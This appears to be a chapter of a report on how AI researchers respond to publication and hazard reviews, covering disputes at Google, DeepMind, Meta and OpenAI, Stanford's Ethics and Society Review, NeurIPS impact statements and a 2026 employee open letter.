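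In 2025, Meta introduced an additional review for papers from FAIR, its fundamental AI research laboratory. According to The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*, some members of FAIR saw this as a new restriction on their freedom to share research. Meta had been pushing the laboratory to contribute more to its products and spend less time publishing work that could help competitors.

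Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light* summarizes a WIRED report that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative economic results, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. Saunders's critical commentary, *What OpenAI Stopped Studying*, describes a company rule against releasing problems without solutions. Such a rule could indefinitely delay a sound study of job losses, since economists can often measure a problem long before anyone knows how to fix it.

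| Company | Apparent purpose of the restriction | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020 | Mixed, including ethics, law and reputation | Objection, and a departure that the two sides describe differently |
| Google DeepMind, reported in 2025 | Commercial secrecy and product reputation | Objection, resignation and possibly evasion |
| Meta, 2025 | Probably commercial secrecy | Objection, and possibly resignation |
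| OpenAI | Reputation and policy | Objection and resignation |

A paper can raise several of these concerns. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes her company's chatbot explain how to make a poison. Publishing the prompt could help poisoners, embarrass the company and show rivals how its safeguards work. If reviewers block the paper and cite safety, she can't easily tell whether safety was the real reason. She will probably be more suspicious if they have already asked her colleagues to use a positive tone. Reviewing papers for reputation may therefore make a company's hazard reviews look like a pretext.

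### The dispute at Google

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics group, and several colleagues wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*, in Vice, she submitted it for internal review on October 7 and received approval the next day. Google later told her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it.

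Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said it ignored recent research on making language models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had received this explanation. He also said Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, which it refused to do (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a last date of employment after her vacation, and that Google had fired her.

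Many of her colleagues thought the company had applied its rules selectively. Dean said that research teams had to allow two weeks for review, but a group of employees used data from internal reviews to dispute this. Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper* quotes Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, as saying that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. If so, the company failed Leventhal's test of consistency, even if its objections to this paper had merit. The timing may also have seemed unfair, since 28 colleagues had already given feedback. Dean had known about the paper since October, according to a WIRED article quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*.

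More than 1,400 Google employees joined a protest. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reports that some scientists outside Google refused to review the company's papers for academic conferences. Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organization, so a wide boycott could have hurt it. Both groups objected openly and hid nothing from Google's reviewers.

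Researchers' objections seem to have had some effect. In February 2021, Dean told staff that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing", according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, a reprint of another Reuters report. The research unit was testing a questionnaire to assess projects' risks and guide scientists through review, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. The questionnaire might make the process more predictable, but if researchers fill it in themselves, they could understate the risks to avoid review.

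The same month, Google dismissed the ethics group's other co-lead, according to *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021). Whatever Google's reasons, the dismissal may have made some employees afraid to object openly, just as some NIH-funded investigators were afraid to criticize their IRBs.

The dispute still provides little evidence of how researchers would respond to a real hazard review. Google's stated objections to Gebru's paper were about its scholarship, and the paper was a warning about risks. A researcher who wanted to prevent harm therefore had a reason to resist the company's decision, but would have had a reason to support reviewers who blocked instructions for building a weapon.

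### Why researchers left

The clearest first-person account of leaving over publication rules is by Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems and spent seven years at Google. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should avoid both promotional language and legalistic hedging. He said DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs. Before he resigned and joined Anthropic, he suggested ways to improve the process to his Google colleagues.

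Carlini acknowledged that he was privileged to be able to leave an otherwise excellent job over what he called a mild annoyance. Well-known AI researchers can often find another employer quickly, so they may have less need to evade a review than a postdoctoral fellow with one grant and no other offers. Carlini chose Anthropic partly because he thought it shared his views on publishing security research. But resigning doesn't always end the risk, because a researcher whose work really was dangerous could look for an employer with looser rules and continue it there without hiding anything from either company.

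At least two employees left OpenAI over its handling of economic research, according to Gizmodo. One was the data scientist Tom Cunningham, who wrote in an internal message that his team was practically functioning as the company's advocacy arm. *Why I left Google DeepMind* is by a former employee who campaigned inside the company against military and government contracts before resigning. That dispute was not about reviewing papers, but the employee, like Carlini, objected openly before leaving.

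Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, told colleagues in September 2025 that he might quit as its chief scientist. Meta's new publication review was one reason, but The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* also mentions the company's choice of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory. LeCun also disagreed with the industry's focus on large language models. In November he said he would leave to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). These reports don't show whether he would have stayed if Meta had not changed its publication rules.

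Figures on departures have the same problem. Zeki Data, a British data company, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that this decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, but the ratio can also fall because hiring slows, even if no more people leave. Current and former staff also told Nolan about other reasons for leaving, including large cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

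Where people went after leaving DeepMind also suggests that many left mainly for reasons other than its publication rules. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Meta had tightened its own publication rules by then, so a researcher who mainly wanted freedom to publish would have had little reason to go there.

### Possible evasion

Carlini's account also comes closest to describing evasion. He wrote that he managed to publish his papers only because he was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He may have published without required approval, which would be evasion, or argued until the reviewers gave in, which would not. He may also have appealed to someone more senior. He chose not to describe his internal complaints in public, so readers cannot tell which he did.

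It is also unclear how much of the review concerned hazards. Carlini's complaint about hedging suggests reviewers cared about how papers made the company look. But he studied ways to attack AI systems, so some of his papers could have raised real questions about misuse. He thought openness would make these systems safer, because researchers still had much to learn about their flaws. This fits the earlier explanation based on lost legitimacy.

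None of the other accounts of these disputes describes a researcher who hid a project or misled reviewers. This is only weak evidence that such behavior is rare, because objections and resignations become public much more easily than evasion. An employee who objects wants others to know, and the press reports a famous scientist's departure. Someone who leaves a danger off a review form has reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovers the omission may prefer to deal with it privately.

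Confidentiality agreements make public evidence even scarcer. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies wrote that such agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. A colleague who knew that a researcher had evaded review might therefore risk a legal dispute by reporting it publicly.

Invented numbers show how little the silence proves. Suppose that 20 researchers at AI companies evade a hazard review, their employers catch one in ten, and one in ten of those cases becomes public. The expected number of public cases is:

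20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2

The public would then most likely hear of no cases at all, even though 20 people had evaded review.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University's review concerns harm to society, so it is closer in purpose to hazard review than the company processes are. It began in 2020 with a grant program at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Applicants write a short statement describing their project's main risks to society and how they will reduce them. The funder judges the proposals' scientific merit, then sends only those it wants to fund to an ethics panel. Applicants must take part to receive the money, so the program reaches people who would not volunteer for an ethics review.

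The Stanford panel reviews projects before they begin, when changing them still takes fairly little work. A company researcher who submits a finished paper may lose a year's work if reviewers block it. The Stanford process may therefore cause less resentment than review before publication, even if both are equally fair.

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) covers the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to include the people affected, unrepresentative data, and dual use (the potential for others to use beneficial research to cause harm). Dual use is the concern closest to hazard review. In surveys and interviews, 58% of researchers said the process had influenced their project's design, and all the researchers were willing to submit future projects to it. They also wanted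 more help in thinking through ethical and social issues.

Michael Bernstein, one of the review's founders, had expected researchers to complain about red tape. In Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, he said he was surprised by how willing they were to take part again and how many thought the process had improved their projects. These answers are evidence that AI researchers can accept outside judgment of their work's risks without resenting it.

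The 100% result is less certain than it looks because the program was small. Even if one researcher from each of the 41 proposals had answered and all had said yes, the true share of unwilling researchers could plausibly be as high as 7%. Those questioned also had a reason to be positive, since their proposals had already passed the merit review and anyone who wanted another grant from the program would have to go through the ethics review again. Willingness to submit a project also doesn't show that a researcher is candid about its dangers, since she could gladly complete the process every year and leave her most worrying idea out of the statement.

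Stanford's experience may not carry over to a large company. David Magnus, another founder, said the biggest challenge was finding a way to handle more proposals. Stanford HAI (2024) also described administrative difficulties and said the process had changed since 2020. A company that reviewed thousands of papers might have to give each author less attention, and the personal treatment that makes a review feel fair would probably be among the first things to decline.

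### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the leading conferences on machine learning, tried a lighter requirement on many more researchers. In 2020 it asked everyone who submitted a paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, both good and bad. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organizers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. But technical reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers.

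The advisers received 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise their impact statements or remove problematic data. Conditional acceptance let authors correct the problem and still publish, unlike the one-line refusal in the earlier example of the company researcher.

Most authors faced no such scrutiny, and their effort varied greatly. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) found that statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, while the longest ran to more than 4,000 words. Authors tended to discuss benefits more than harms, though some examined ethical problems in depth. NeurIPS was requiring the statements for the first time and had given authors little guidance and few examples, so short statements may reflect uncertainty as well as indifference.

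In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Abuhamad and Rheault asked 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference, how they had reacted to the broader impact statement requirement. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), respondents expressed "nonchalance" about the statement and considered it a "burden", although most had spent less than two hours writing it. They may not have considered it unjust, since an author can find a form tedious and still accept that the conference has the right to require it.

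These results suggest that researchers can satisfy a requirement without giving it much thought. An author who spends ten minutes listing benefits complies with the rule, but the conference's organizers learn almost nothing about the work's dangers. In a hazard review, such minimal compliance could be nearly as harmful as evasion if the reviewers relied on the author to identify the hazard.

The conference's rules also made deliberate avoidance hard to recognize. Authors who submitted theoretical papers could say that they foresaw no impact on society, and opt-out rates varied widely. An author who had thought of a harmful use might write this to avoid questions, and researchers who analyze the statements afterward can't distinguish it from an honest answer unless they know what the author believed. In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asks authors whether they have considered possible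 negative effects, but it still depends on honest answers.

### The 2026 open letter

Many employees of AI companies support some restraint on the field as a whole. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools to slow AI development if necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

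A small minority of employees signed the letter. By Andrew Trask's count, 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). These shares are rough because Trask took staff numbers from LinkedIn and included people who do no research. Employees who didn't sign weren't necessarily opposed, since Trask made the count within about a day of the letter's release and some may not have heard about it yet.

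*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day the letter appeared, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have been afraid to take a public position even though senior executives had signed. An employee who worries about signing a letter would probably be much more reluctant to admit evading a review.

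Signing the letter is not evidence that someone complies with hazard review. The signers asked for measures that would slow every leading company together, so that none would fall behind its rivals, but a hazard review can stop one researcher's paper while a competitor publishes something similar. A researcher could sincerely want the industry to slow down and still consider her own reviewers biased or ill-informed, just as the medical investigators who complained about IRBs still thought it important to protect human subjects.
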